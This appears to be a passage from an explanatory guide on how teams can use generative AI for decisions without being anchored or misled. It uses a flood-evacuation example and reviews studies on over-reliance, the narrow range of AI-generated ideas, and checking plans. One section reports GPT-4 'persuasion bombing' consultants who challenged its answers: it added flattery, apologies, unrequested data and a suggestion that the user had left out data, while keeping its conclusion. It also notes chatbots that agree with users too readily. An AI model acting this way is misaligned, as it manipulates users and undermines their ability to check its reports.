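In another test, participants had to work out whether an Afghan governor was hostile to the United States. Those with field experience considered an average of 1.4 explanations, laypeople 1.2 and trained novices 0.8. People left to themselves may therefore consider only one explanation of an unclear situation and feel fairly sure of it.

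### What an early AI summary can displace

Sieck and colleagues did not study AI, but their findings about anchors suggest why an early summary could matter. Suppose someone on the flood team asks the tool what is happening before anyone else has spoken. The tool has no record of the call about Mill Street, and it gives a clear account: the river will cover the low roads in 90 minutes, and the task is to get the buses out first. When members then hear about the call, they will probably take it as the first sign of that flood and not ask why the call doesn't match the gauge.

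The summary can also make members' views more alike. Five people thinking separately might begin with three accounts of the situation, but if they have all read the same summary, they may begin with only one. They could then mistake their agreement for confirmation, much as NaviHealth's file could show two approvals that both started from the same estimate.

Guan and Rieh point out that users of a generated synthesis may not see how the software chose its sources, how it weighed conflicting evidence or what it excluded. A member who had already written "water in Mill Street, gauge low" would notice that the summary leaves this out, while someone who starts with the summary has less reason to look for what is missing.

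An AI account can still help people who have no explanation, or who have all settled on the same wrong one. A language model might well have suggested to the readers of the Kosovo case that parents were keeping the students at home. The team therefore needs a way to get such suggestions without letting the first one shape all its later thinking.

### Writing first and asking the AI second

Before anyone opens the tool or discusses the situation, each member spends four minutes writing down:

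1. the problem, in one sentence
2. two or three explanations of what is happening
3. the missing facts that would help to choose between them
4. how confident they are in their preferred explanation, from 0 to 100 per cent.

Writing separately stops the most senior person's opinion from anchoring everyone else's. People are asked for more than one explanation because they consider few unless prompted. The confidence figure helps the team find disagreements between people who both feel sure, but the Kosovo case shows the risk of simply following whoever is most confident.

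The flood team's notes might look like this, with only each member's preferred explanation shown.

| Member | The problem | Why there is water in Mill Street | Missing fact | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | Everyone must leave before the low roads flood | The river has risen early | How fast it is rising | 80% |
| Hydrologist | The forecast may not cover what is happening | A drain has blocked | Whether the drain is clear | 60% |
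| Police officer | The buses have fewer routes than the map shows | Debris at the closed bridge is diverting the river | What the bridge looks like now | 50% |
| Transport officer | Some drivers may not reach the depot | The river has risen early | When the depot road will flood | 50% |
| Social-care officer | Some residents cannot get to a bus | A water main has burst | Whether nearby homes have running water | 30% |

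The team spends the next five minutes comparing notes. Members have named four causes for the water and, more importantly, five different problems. The head asks which missing fact someone could find out fastest, rather than trying to settle all of this by discussion. The police officer radios a patrol near the bridge.

The team consults the AI tool only after forming its own explanations. It gives the tool the facts and these explanations, and asks for two others that fit the facts, each with an observation that would rule it out. It does not ask which explanation is right. The tool might suggest that an upstream reservoir has released water, which nobody had considered. The hydrologist can check this with one call to the reservoir's operator, so the suggestion is useful even if it is wrong.

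Guan and Rieh propose something similar for software that teams share. It would keep members' competing interpretations separate, each linked to its evidence, until people decide what to do with them. In their example, a financial analyst thinks that a certain change in the credit markets predicts falling share prices. After she has formed this hypothesis, the software alerts her that she has not considered the times when the change occurred and prices held up, so she has an idea of her own to test.

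The patrol reports that branches have piled up against the closed bridge and the river is flowing around it into Mill Street. The low roads nearby will flood well before the forecast time. If the head had relied on the explanation given with the most confidence, which was her own, she would have been right that the river was responsible but might have sent buses towards the bridge.

Including five minutes for the AI tool, the procedure takes 14 of the team's 90 minutes. The transport officer can call in drivers before it ends, since the team will need them whichever account of the flood is right.

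### Does judging first protect people's judgement?

Doctors accepted bad advice from software long before generative AI. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (Jussupow, Spohrer and colleagues, 2021) cites research from 2004 on mammograms, in which experienced physicians failed to overrule incorrect advice in 33 to 48 per cent of cases. Explaining the software's advice often made little difference, though many researchers had hoped it would help people catch more mistakes.

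In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tried cognitive forcing, a technique from medicine that interrupts a person's quick reaction at the moment of decision, for example with a checklist or a pause, so that they have to think about the case. In the experiment, 199 members of the public looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI offered suggestions, but it identified the right ingredient only 75 per cent of the time.

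In some conditions, participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. In others, they had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, click a button to ask for it, or give their own answer before seeing it, which they could then revise. The table shows how often they chose the right ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
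| Questions where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI system was wrong, cognitive forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy that people had lost by seeing its advice. Forcing made no significant difference to accuracy across all the questions. The system was wrong on a quarter of them, so the figures imply that people did about five percentage points worse with forcing when the system was right, although this difference could be due to chance.

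The study also does not show that judging first in particular caused the gain, because Buçinca and colleagues pooled the three forcing designs and found no significant differences between them. Participants rated these designs as more complex than the ordinary ones. The task included spotting an ingredient to remove and choosing the best replacement. When the AI system was wrong, only people who said they enjoyed demanding thought became significantly better at the whole task, though others also became better at spotting the ingredient.

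Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested judging first more directly in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. They describe their 48 participants as physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's recommendation just before hearing each recording. The other half listened, gave an answer and rated their confidence, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.

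The researchers told everyone that the system had achieved 96 per cent accuracy in earlier testing, but they had edited its recommendations so that it was right on 90 per cent of the first ten sounds, 60 per cent of the next ten, then 50 per cent and finally none. In the last block they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something had gone wrong.

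Across both groups, accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. In the last block, participants who had judged first were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for the others. There were only two possible answers and the system was always wrong, so every wrong answer matched its advice, and those who had judged first agreed with it almost half the time.

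They could still hear the difference between the sounds. Their first answers did not become significantly less accurate over the four blocks. From the second block onwards, people did worse with the AI's help than this group had done without it. Many had reached the right answer and then given it up. Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants said without being asked that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when asked directly whether it had changed.

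The trial gives stronger evidence that judging first did not help than that it did harm. The groups did not differ significantly over the whole experiment. Their patterns across the four blocks did differ, but the gap in the last block is little more than one heart sound per person. A simple calculation from the published averages and spreads gives this gap a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −2 to 27 percentage points, so it could be due to chance. Schlicker and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the wrong recommendations in that block from the effect of the mismatched pictures.

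### Why the experiments point in different directions

Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that physicians doubted themselves before they doubted the system. Physicians who judged first became less confident in their initial answers across the blocks, although their accuracy held up, and they lost this confidence before they lost trust in the system. Someone who repeatedly sees a supposedly 96 per cent accurate system contradict her answers might reasonably conclude that she is the one making mistakes, and judging first would have made each contradiction more obvious.

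The order of events may also matter. The group that saw the recommendation first listened to the heart afterwards, so they considered the evidence last before answering. The group that judged first saw the recommendation last and could change their answer without replaying the sound. In the meal experiment, by contrast, people who saw the suggestion immediately could accept it after hardly looking at the photograph, so making them stop and think could help more.

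Judging first could also make people more likely to reject good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* argues that physicians often dismiss correct AI suggestions because they prefer their own first impressions. *The EU AI Act*, a guide for healthcare facilities, calls this confirmation bias, and warns that clinicians may also accept advice too easily when it matches what they already think. Writing an opinion down could strengthen either habit. There is a hint of the first habit in the heart-sound trial. In the first block, the system was right 90 per cent of the time and the physicians only 81 per cent, so they must have overruled some of its correct advice.

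### When the step is worth its time

These two experiments are only part of the research on judging first, and neither closely resembles the flood team's procedure. Participants worked alone through a long series of short questions, and the AI system recommended one answer to each. The flood team has a single unclear situation, writes down several explanations and asks the tool for alternatives. This procedure might avoid the contest between a person's answer and the machine's that seems to have undermined the physicians, but the experiments do not show that it would.

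The case for judging first is strongest when people have information that the software lacks, the situation has several plausible readings, and the team cannot undo a mistake. The case is weak for routine classification by a system that has proved more accurate than its reviewers, and a reviewer with 120 cases a day would not have time to judge most of them first.

The flood team can address what went wrong in the trial by adding a rule. Anyone who wants to change their written view after consulting the AI tool would first have to recheck the evidence and name the fact that changed their mind. The tool's disagreement would count as such a fact only if the tool had a good record on similar cases. The hydrologist could drop her blocked-drain explanation because of what the patrol saw at the bridge, but not because the tool's account sounded more confident than hers. Nobody in the trial had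 to follow such a rule, so it still needs testing.

Recording first answers is useful even if it does not improve the immediate decision. In the heart-sound trial, researchers could see from the first answers that the physicians' own judgement had held up while their final answers got worse. A hospital that kept both first and final answers could notice that its doctors' first answers increasingly disagreed with a system's, even if no individual doctor noticed. Schlicker and colleagues think hospitals and developers are better placed than busy physicians to notice such changes. They add that making an independent assessment may help doctors keep their skills, although it lengthens each diagnosis.

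### Software that supports interpretation

The flood team's procedure works around a tool designed to produce answers. Comes (2026) argues in *Sensemaking AI* that designers should build AI to help groups interpret a situation, rather than focus on finding the best solution to a predefined problem.

Comes argues that a program can search for the best plan only if it has a fixed goal and a way to measure success. In a crisis, people often disagree about what the problem is, and their goals change as they learn more. Software that finds the fastest evacuation before the team has agreed on its goal may have solved the wrong problem. The plan can then be hard to abandon because, as she points out, decisions change the information and choices available later, for example once buses have left for one side of town.

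She proposes three areas of research:

- **Sensemaking-aware automation** would keep several interpretations open. When a situation becomes too uncertain, a system might slow down, show where its information came from, invite dissent and return the decision to people.
- **Collective agency** concerns control over networks of many people and many AI systems. One idea is a circuit breaker that stops a chain of automated decisions before it spreads.
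- **Value-aware sensemaking** would make a system's assumptions about what matters visible and open to revision. It would also mark the trade-offs that people refuse to let a calculation make.

Comes supports the agenda with a review of 101 papers on "human-centred AI", a field that aims to design AI around people's needs. In 66 of them, the AI system helps one person make a decision, while only 13 study teams of people and AI. Explainability appears in 45 papers, but human control in only 14. This suggests that researchers have paid little attention to groups like the flood team. However, Comes classified the papers alone and searched only for work that uses the term "human-centred AI", so the count would miss research on teams under other labels.

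Comes has not tested whether the software proposed in the agenda would lead to better decisions. The agenda also stresses keeping interpretations open, which a team with 90 minutes can do only for a while. Optimisation suits much of the team's work, such as assigning drivers once the head has decided how many buses must go where.

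## Using AI to widen the range of options

The flood team now knows why there is water in Mill Street but still has to work out what it could do. AI can supply plans quickly. In 2025 the US Air Force tested how much faster than people AI was, and whether its plans would work.

### The Air Force's planning trials

The trials, known as DASH, took place at an Air Force battle laboratory in Las Vegas. For DASH-2, in the summer of 2025, six companies and one Air Force team had two weeks to write software that would help crews match weapons to targets. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that Major General Robert Claude told reporters the AI tools produced 10 plans in about eight seconds, while staff using their usual methods produced three in about 16 minutes. By the article's calculation, the software produced plans about 400 times faster.

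Some of the software's plans were unworkable. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, the general gives the example of a plan that relies on an infrared weapon without allowing for cloud. A reviewer would need to know about both the weapon and the weather to spot the mistake.

The service's press release, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, is more favourable. It reports that the software was about as accurate as people, but people make bad plans too, so this could be true even if many of the software's plans were bad. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. The release also mentions a case in which 70 per cent of the recommendations were valid, and says one change to the algorithm would have raised this above 90 per cent.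 Even at 90 per cent, someone would have to find the 30 invalid solutions in a list of 300.

In DASH-3 that autumn, American, Canadian and British crews had an hour to solve less familiar problems, such as protecting a disabled ship. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent of the plans people made. AI tools produced plans in less than a minute, while people took around 19 minutes.

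The Air Force produced these figures itself and has published too little about its method for outsiders to check them. Its account leaves out how many people took part, how many plans the judges scored, what made a plan viable and how the other tools performed. Comparing the best of several tools with people in general also favours the software.

Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the programme, gave further caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The Air Force had deliberately put the crews under stress and given them problems outside their normal training. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but people forgot parts of it, while the company with the best tool had reorganised all the data for its program to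 use. None of the tools was ready for operational use.

The difference in speed is so large that it would probably remain in a fairer test, but the difference in quality might shrink a great deal if experienced crews worked on familiar problems.

The published results also do not show how much the plans differed from one another. Ohlund illustrated the value of having many plans with a bomber that could attack from several directions, each with its own risks and supporting aircraft. A commander might well want such a list, but its plans differ only in how to carry out a bombing raid.

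### Many ideas, little variety

Researchers can measure how similar ideas are. Software converts each idea into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compares two lists using a measure called cosine similarity, which is close to 0 for unrelated ideas and 1 for identical ones. In examples from *Prompting Diverse Ideas* (Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch, 2024), a heated mug and a desk lamp score 0.36, while two clothing repair kits score 0.82.

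Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, compared 200 product ideas that business students proposed in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, with 200 from GPT-4, a 2023 model. The students and GPT-4 both had to suggest products for college students that cost no more than $50. Young Americans then rated how likely they would be to buy each product, and 35 of the 40 highest-rated ideas were GPT-4's.

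But GPT-4's ideas were much more alike, with an average similarity of 0.41 or 0.43, depending on the prompt, compared with 0.22 for the students' ideas. At least 80 per cent of the gap remained after the researchers used software to reword all the ideas, so writing style was not the main cause. They found less variety in AI-generated ideas in all five datasets they examined, including their own.

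People who use the same AI tool can also produce more similar work. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026) recounts Doshi and Hauser's (2024) finding that access to generative AI improved ratings of individual writers' creativity but made their stories more similar. In 2025 Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch reanalysed experiments in which people had used ChatGPT for creative tasks. One task was to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. The Mack Institute's *New in Nature* reports that 94 per cent of ChatGPT users' ideas shared concepts with others. Nine people independently called their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle", according to Axios' *Study* (2025).

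None of those nine could have noticed the problem alone, because each saw only one castle. If members of the flood team each asked the same tool for a plan, they could mistake its similar answers for agreement, just as they could if they had all read the same summary.

More variety does not always mean better options. In Terwiesch and colleagues' study, the student ideas least like GPT-4's tended to appeal less to buyers. Kornish and Ulrich (2011), in *Opportunity Spaces in Innovation*, had already found that the most unusual human ideas were not generally the most valuable. A team that needs one decent plan quickly may therefore do well with a conventional one. Variety matters more when a single fact, such as a flooded road, could make every plan on the list unworkable.

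The students also set a high standard for variety, because fifty of them had worked separately. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that pooling individuals' ideas probably gives more variety than any one person or brainstorming team would. Five people in a hurry may think of only a few options, so AI could still widen their range, provided it does not replace their own ideas.

Ideas can differ in content but share the same basic approach, as thirty bus plans do if they differ only in the route. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) identified earlier work that had probably inspired published papers, then asked language models to develop new ideas from it. The models relied heavily on connecting existing lines of research and combining methods, whereas the published papers took a wider range of approaches.

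### What makes generated ideas more varied

Terwiesch and colleagues tested several remedies on the product task. The table gives the variety scores, calculated as 1 minus the average similarity. All the ideas came from GPT-4o except the students' ideas and the pooled ones.

| Source of the ideas | Variety |
|---|---|
| Students working separately | 0.773 |
| Ideas pooled from four companies' models | 0.763 |
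| Random personas, such as a nursing student on night shifts | 0.757 |
| New solutions to problems that students had identified | 0.739 |
| Random constraints, such as folding flat to fit an envelope | 0.735 |
| Short drafts that the model revised to make them more different | 0.698 |
| An ordinary request | 0.679 |
| Existing ideas that the model twice made "bolder" | 0.575 |
| One idea from each of many fresh sessions | 0.452 |

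The most useful warning from the results is that fresh sessions can repeat the same ideas. Unlike asking another person, opening a new chat means asking the same model without a record of its earlier answers, so it can keep giving the most likely ones. Asking for bolder ideas also backfired. Many of the revised products had an added scent, which suggests that the model had only a few ways of making something seem daring.

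Pooling models barely improved on the most varied single model, which scored 0.756. The main advantage of pooling is that a team does not need to know in advance which model is the most varied. Choosing a newer model does not guarantee variety either. One released in January 2025 scored only 0.495 because it proposed so many desk organisers.

Ordinary personas may help most. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), the first ideas from groups of ten ordinary personas covered about 9.5 distinct combinations of categories, slightly more than the 9.0 covered by groups of ten people. Personas that the researchers described as creative produced less varied ideas. The persona of a bus driver or a wheelchair user might therefore be more useful to the flood team than that of a "visionary planner".

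Asking for more ideas widens the range slowly, if at all. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024) found that further requests soon produced mostly duplicates. Terwiesch and colleagues are more optimistic, because the average distance from a student's idea to the nearest GPT-4o idea kept falling as the number of GPT-4o ideas rose from 100 to 1,000. But it fell by only about an eighth, and some of the students' ideas remained far from anything the model had produced.

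All of these tests used models released by early 2025, and none involved emergency plans. They give a team good reason to vary its requests, but they do not show which kind of variation would work best in a flood.

### A procedure for generating options

A team can combine these findings in seven steps:

1. Before opening the tool, each member writes down two or three things the team could do.
2. Someone runs the tool several times, changing the goal or a constraint each time.
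3. A different person writes at least one of the requests, or the team uses another company's model.
4. The team merges options that amount to the same thing.
5. It asks what all the remaining options assume, then looks for one that does without that assumption.
6. It adds doing nothing and waiting.
7. It stops according to a rule that it set at the start.

Meincke also recommends starting with people's ideas and using several models, according to Knowledge at Wharton. In the flood team, the police officer might suggest walking the residents of Mill Street uphill, and the transport officer might suggest sending buses along a higher road. The team could then ask the tool how to move the most people before the roads flood. In a second request, they could ask for a plan that starts with the residents who cannot leave home unaided, and in a third, for one that avoids every road near the river.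 Each request defines the problem differently, so the three are more likely to produce different plans than asking for "30 more".

The team needs a practical rule for merging plans. It could treat two plans as one option if they require the same orders in the next ten minutes and the team could switch between them later. It would then merge plans that differ only in the order they fill the shelters. A plan that sends the buses across the river would stay separate, because the team could not easily bring them back. The rule might reduce thirty plans to four.

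All four options might be based on the assumption that everyone has to leave by road. Without that assumption, the team could consider moving people upstairs in solid buildings or borrowing boats. Either could be a terrible idea, but the team can only find out by testing it.

A request for evacuation plans is also unlikely to produce the option of not evacuating. The team should include doing nothing because it is the baseline each plan has to improve on. Some homes may stay dry, and moving a frail resident carries risks. Waiting is a separate option, and the team should specify what it is waiting for and when it will stop, as in "wait ten minutes for the next gauge reading, then choose". Without a deadline, the team could end up doing nothing even though nobody chose to.

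The flood team might stop after ten minutes, or sooner if two different requests in a row add no new options after merging. It should also limit how many options it keeps. If it has 30 minutes for testing and each option takes ten, it can keep three. The head should choose those three herself, because letting the tool cut the list would delegate much of the decision.

### Estimating what the team has missed

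With more time, a team can estimate how many options it has not yet seen. Suppose the town later draws up a long-term flood plan. One round of suggestions gives 12 distinct options and a second gives 10, with six appearing in both. The town has seen 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 options. It can estimate the total as:

12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20 options

The first round produced 12 options. The second produced ten, six of which were already in the first. If the first round also found 60 per cent of all possible options, the total is 20. The two rounds together produced 16 different options, so about four remain unseen.

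Ecologists estimate the size of animal populations with a method called capture-recapture. They catch some fish, mark them, release them and see how many marked fish turn up in the next catch. Kornish and Ulrich applied a version of this method to 1,368 ideas from students. They assumed at first that a topic has a fixed number of ideas, *T*, and that each is equally likely to come up. Under these assumptions, after someone has generated *n* ideas, the chance that the next one is new is e^(−*n*/*T*), and the expected number of different ideas so far is *T*(1 − e^(−*n*/*T*)). Frequent repeats therefore imply a small *T*. Kornish and Ulrich estimated about 1,000 ideas for their narrowest topic and more than 2,000 for broader ones.

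Meincke and colleagues later used the method on GPT-4, counting two ideas as the same if their similarity was at least 0.8. With an ordinary prompt, 13.8 per cent of about 1,200 ideas were repeats, which implied that the model could produce around 3,700 different ideas. When the prompt told the model to draft ideas and then make them more different, the estimate rose to 4,700, even though the topic was the same. As the researchers acknowledge, the method estimates only how many ideas a particular technique can reach, not how many are possible.

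For the same reason, two similar rounds make the estimate too low. Suppose 40 options exist. Two independent rounds of 12 and 10 would share about three, since 12 × 10 ÷ 40 = 3, and the formula would correctly give 40. But if both rounds use the same model and nearly the same request, they will tend to produce many of the same options. If they shared six, the estimate would fall to 20. If they shared nine, it would be about 13, which is also the number of different options the town had seen, so the list would look complete even though 27 options were missing.

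Making the rounds deliberately different can cause the opposite error. If one request requires buses and the next forbids them, the lists will barely overlap and the estimate will be too high. With such short lists, the estimate also depends on which options the team treats as the same. If the town decided that two of its six shared options didn't match across the lists, the estimate would rise from 20 to 30.

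Software engineers have used these estimates to decide when to stop looking for faults in a program. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) explain in *A Comprehensive Evaluation* that estimating the remaining faults could give inspectors a more objective basis for stopping. But *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models* warns that the estimates are sometimes far too high or too low. A team should therefore use them cautiously. If two similar rounds have few options in common, the team has good reason to keep looking, but a large overlap may show only that the rounds were alike.

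### Whoever makes the list shapes the choice

The procedure resembles Andersson and Elmqvist's proposal to treat generative AI as a creative medium, like a potter's clay, with people curating the possibilities it produces. The flood team would shape the conditions by telling the tool which roads are open and who needs help, then see what plans emerge. To "stir" the material, in Andersson and Elmqvist's term, someone might tell the tool that the road to the bus depot has flooded and see how the plans change. The head would then compare the results and choose one to develop.

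Andersson and Elmqvist think stirring is essential because language models tend to smooth over conflict and settle on an agreeable answer too soon. They compare the person to an artist who designs a program to generate images and owns the system rather than its every output.

One objection is that people can choose only from the options they see, so whoever generates the list also shapes the choice. If every plan uses buses, the head can compare them carefully and still never consider moving people upstairs. Andersson and Elmqvist themselves cite a warning from the design researcher Peter Dalsgaard that polished AI output can lead designers to refine its surface instead of rethinking the problem. *Peeling Back the Layers* (Goodarzi, 2026) also describes AI output as changing how people perceive a problem. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a DASH-3 participant, praised the AI tools for providing "a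 solid starting point" and described some of their plans as "about 80% solutions", but someone who sets out to complete the other 20 per cent has already accepted most of the plan.

Experiments only partly support the objection. *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) compared language models that asked people questions with models that made suggestions. People's ideas became more varied after they answered questions. Suggestions narrowed the range of ideas in a task about finding unusual uses for objects, but not in a later study of product ideas. The researchers think the product ideas didn't narrow because people still had to identify a real need themselves.

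Human advisers also shape choices, as officials do when they draft options for a minister. But a minister can ask several officials with different experience, whereas many organisations may be asking the same few models. Organisations can still use AI to generate options, but the decision owner should treat making the list as part of the decision.

Stepping in while the tool is still developing the plans gives the head more influence over the list than picking from 30 finished ones, but she has to know what to change. If it never occurs to her that people could stay in the town, she will not ask the tool to consider it. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) points out that studies of sameness have rarely varied the stage at which people contribute, so they offer little guidance on when she should step in.

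The flood team could also have the tool ask questions before it lists any plans, drawing on the experiments on questions and suggestions. If it asked what kinds of buildings are in the low-lying district, the social-care officer might reply that most of her residents live in three-storey blocks. Someone on the team might then suggest moving them upstairs before the tool listed its first bus plan.

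## Testing options that all look plausible

The flood team has merged the tool's 30 plans and its own ideas into a handful of options that all read well. If the head picks the one that reads best, she will have very little evidence that it will work.

### Why plausibility is weak evidence

A feature of a plan is evidence that the plan is sound only if sound plans have it more often than unsound ones. Polished writing used to be some evidence of soundness, because careless planners often left gaps. Suppose 70 per cent of the plans that reach a manager are sound, and that 90 per cent of the sound plans read well, compared with 45 per cent of the unsound ones. Of 1,000 plans, 630 sound and 135 unsound plans would read well, so a plan that read well would have an 82 per cent chance of being sound (630 ÷ 765).

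A generative tool writes sound and unsound plans in the same assured style. Suppose 70 per cent of its plans are sound, and 95 per cent of both sound and unsound plans read well. A plan that reads well then still has a 70 per cent chance of being sound, so the manager has learned nothing from the writing. These percentages are invented, and an expert reader might notice more. But Mitchell and colleagues report that even experienced programmers take shortcuts when they oversee AI agents, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do.

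Good text also takes much longer to check than to generate. One person would need five hours to check the tool's 30 plans at ten minutes each. Asking the tool for more detail adds to the checking time, since every extra paragraph contains more claims.

A language model can write a good case for almost any option. The team can see this by asking for the strongest case for using buses and, in a separate session, the strongest case for keeping people where they are. If both are convincing, the head cannot use the quality of the argument to choose between them. The factual claims in the arguments may still be useful. If one argument depends on the higher road staying dry until four o'clock, the hydrologist can check that.

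A manager may find some advice convincing because it uses buzzwords they have heard elsewhere. Fortune (2026) describes research led by Esade Business School in which several language models gave advice on a workplace issue. The models tended to give the answer that best matched current buzzwords rather than the one that best suited the scenario.

### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured how often people accept confident wrong answers. They define "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI system's output with minimal scrutiny, letting it replace one's own reasoning. They distinguish this from offloading, in which someone gives part of a task to a tool, such as a calculator, but keeps thinking about the problem.

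Their preprint reports three experiments with a total of 1,372 people. Each person answered seven puzzles in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants with access to a chatbot, built on GPT-4o, could consult it as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, always with a short explanation.

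In the first experiment, 238 people had access to the chatbot and 121 did not. Those with access used it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its right answers 93 per cent of the time and its wrong answers 80 per cent of the time. The table shows how many puzzles people solved in the first and third experiments, including puzzles for which they never opened the chatbot.

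| | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 46% | 71% | 32% |
| Third experiment, no reward | 42% | 69% | 31% |
| Third experiment, reward and feedback | 64% | 81% | 46% |

Having the chatbot also made people more confident. In the first experiment their average confidence was 77 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for people working alone, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

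The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds for each puzzle. When the chatbot was wrong, people who used it at least twice solved 12 per cent of the puzzles with this limit and 20 per cent without it. When it was right, they solved 71 per cent with the limit, while people working alone under the same limit solved 33 per cent. A team with a deadline therefore has more to gain from a good tool, but is also less protected from a bad tool's mistakes.

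In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42 per cent of the time, about twice as often as the others. But they still did much worse when the chatbot was wrong than when they had no chatbot. Few teams could use this remedy, because nobody will tell the head after each plan whether she judged it correctly.

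The 80 per cent figure probably overstates how often people stopped thinking. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach by themselves, and people without it got more than half of the puzzles wrong, so some participants who "followed" a wrong answer may already have reached it. The drop from 46 to 32 per cent is better evidence, because the experiment randomised who had the chatbot and when it was wrong. The chatbot was also wrong far more often than most organisations would tolerate, and Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a more accurate system can be the best choice.

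### When people challenge the model

A sceptical user might ask the tool to justify its answer. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study in which 72 consultants at Boston Consulting Group did this while using GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers, including Kate Kellogg of MIT, logged 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in the model's replies.

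When consultants questioned an answer, GPT-4 first produced more statistics to support it. If they persisted, its replies added apologies, flattery and assurances of transparency, but kept the original conclusion. Further questions brought a wider mix of appeals to logic, credibility and partnership. One reply apologised for the confusion and then suggested that the user had not provided financial data. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that the model flooded users with data and analyses they had not requested. Challenging an answer could therefore leave a consultant with more to check.

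Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives the study's size as 244 consultants rather than 72. Perhaps 244 did the task and 72 of them tried to check the model's answers. Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues (2026), in *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?*, describe how all 244 worked. About 60 per cent kept up a dialogue with GPT-4 throughout, 27 per cent let it do nearly everything, and 14 per cent used it only for selected parts of the analysis. The selective users recommended the correct brand most often, but the consultants chose their own way of working, so the selective users may already have been better analysts. Some of those in constant dialogue asked GPT-4 to check its own work, and its confident justification convinced them of a wrong answer.

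In a blog post, Stephen Downes objects that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and doubts that the task had a correct answer. If it had none, GPT-4 was sometimes defending a reasonable view, as a person might. Newer models may respond differently to challenges, and they may also give in too easily, since Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which chatbots agreed with users more readily than people did. A model's response to questioning, whether it defends its plan or abandons it, is therefore weak evidence of whether the plan is good. Walsh's account recommends checking facts outside the chat.

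### A procedure for testing options

The team can test its options in six steps, most of which rely on evidence from outside the tool:

1. Before anyone reads the plans, the decision owner writes down what a good plan must achieve and what would rule a plan out.
2. The team removes the plans that those conditions rule out, and the owner cuts the rest to as many as there is time to check.
3. Members list the facts that each remaining plan depends on and check them at their source.
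4. They look for evidence against each plan.
5. They imagine that the plan has failed and ask why.
6. The owner chooses, using the criteria from the first step.

Writing the criteria before reading the plans makes it harder to change them to suit an attractive plan. The head of the flood team might decide that a good plan gets the most people away from the water in the time available, and rule out any plan that uses the closed bridge, needs more buses than the depot has, or leaves a resident who cannot move unaided without a named helper. If she had read the plans first, she might have admired a fast one and decided that speed mattered most. As with the team's written views of the situation, she can still change a criterion if she names the fact that changed her mind.

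She keeps three options: sending buses along the higher road, walking people uphill, and moving residents upstairs in the three-storey blocks. To check facts at their source, the transport officer calls the depot about drivers, and the police officer radios a patrol about the road.

### How much checking can achieve

To estimate the value of these checks, suppose that 21 of the tool's 30 plans are sound and nine are not. If a plan's appearance is unrelated to its soundness, a plan the head picks on appearance will be unsound 30 per cent of the time. If the team spends 60 of its 90 minutes on checks that take ten minutes each, it can check six plans.

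Suppose also that a check catches 80 per cent of unsound plans and passes all the sound ones. Of every 100 plans the team might check, the 70 sound ones would pass, and so would six of the 30 unsound ones. The chance that a plan is unsound even though it passed is:

0.06 ÷ (0.70 + 0.06) = 0.06 ÷ 0.76, or about 8 per cent

One check therefore cuts the risk from 30 per cent to about 8 per cent. Checking five more plans gives the head more to choose from but does not lower the risk in the plan she picks. If a second check of the same plan also catches 80 per cent of the unsound plans that the first one missed, the risk falls to about 2 per cent (0.012 ÷ 0.712). The team might do better to check three plans twice than six plans once.

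As with NaviHealth's approvals, a second check adds little if it relies on the same information as the first. If both checks use the same out-of-date map, the risk could stay at 8 per cent. The risk also depends on how many unsound plans each check catches. A quick read that caught only 20 per cent would leave the risk at about 26 per cent.

The calculation treats the plans' failures as independent. Generated plans often share assumptions, so the team should first check the fact that most of them depend on. Members can also make calls at the same time, which may matter a lot now that the river is reaching Mill Street early and the team may not have a full hour.

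### Analysis of competing hypotheses

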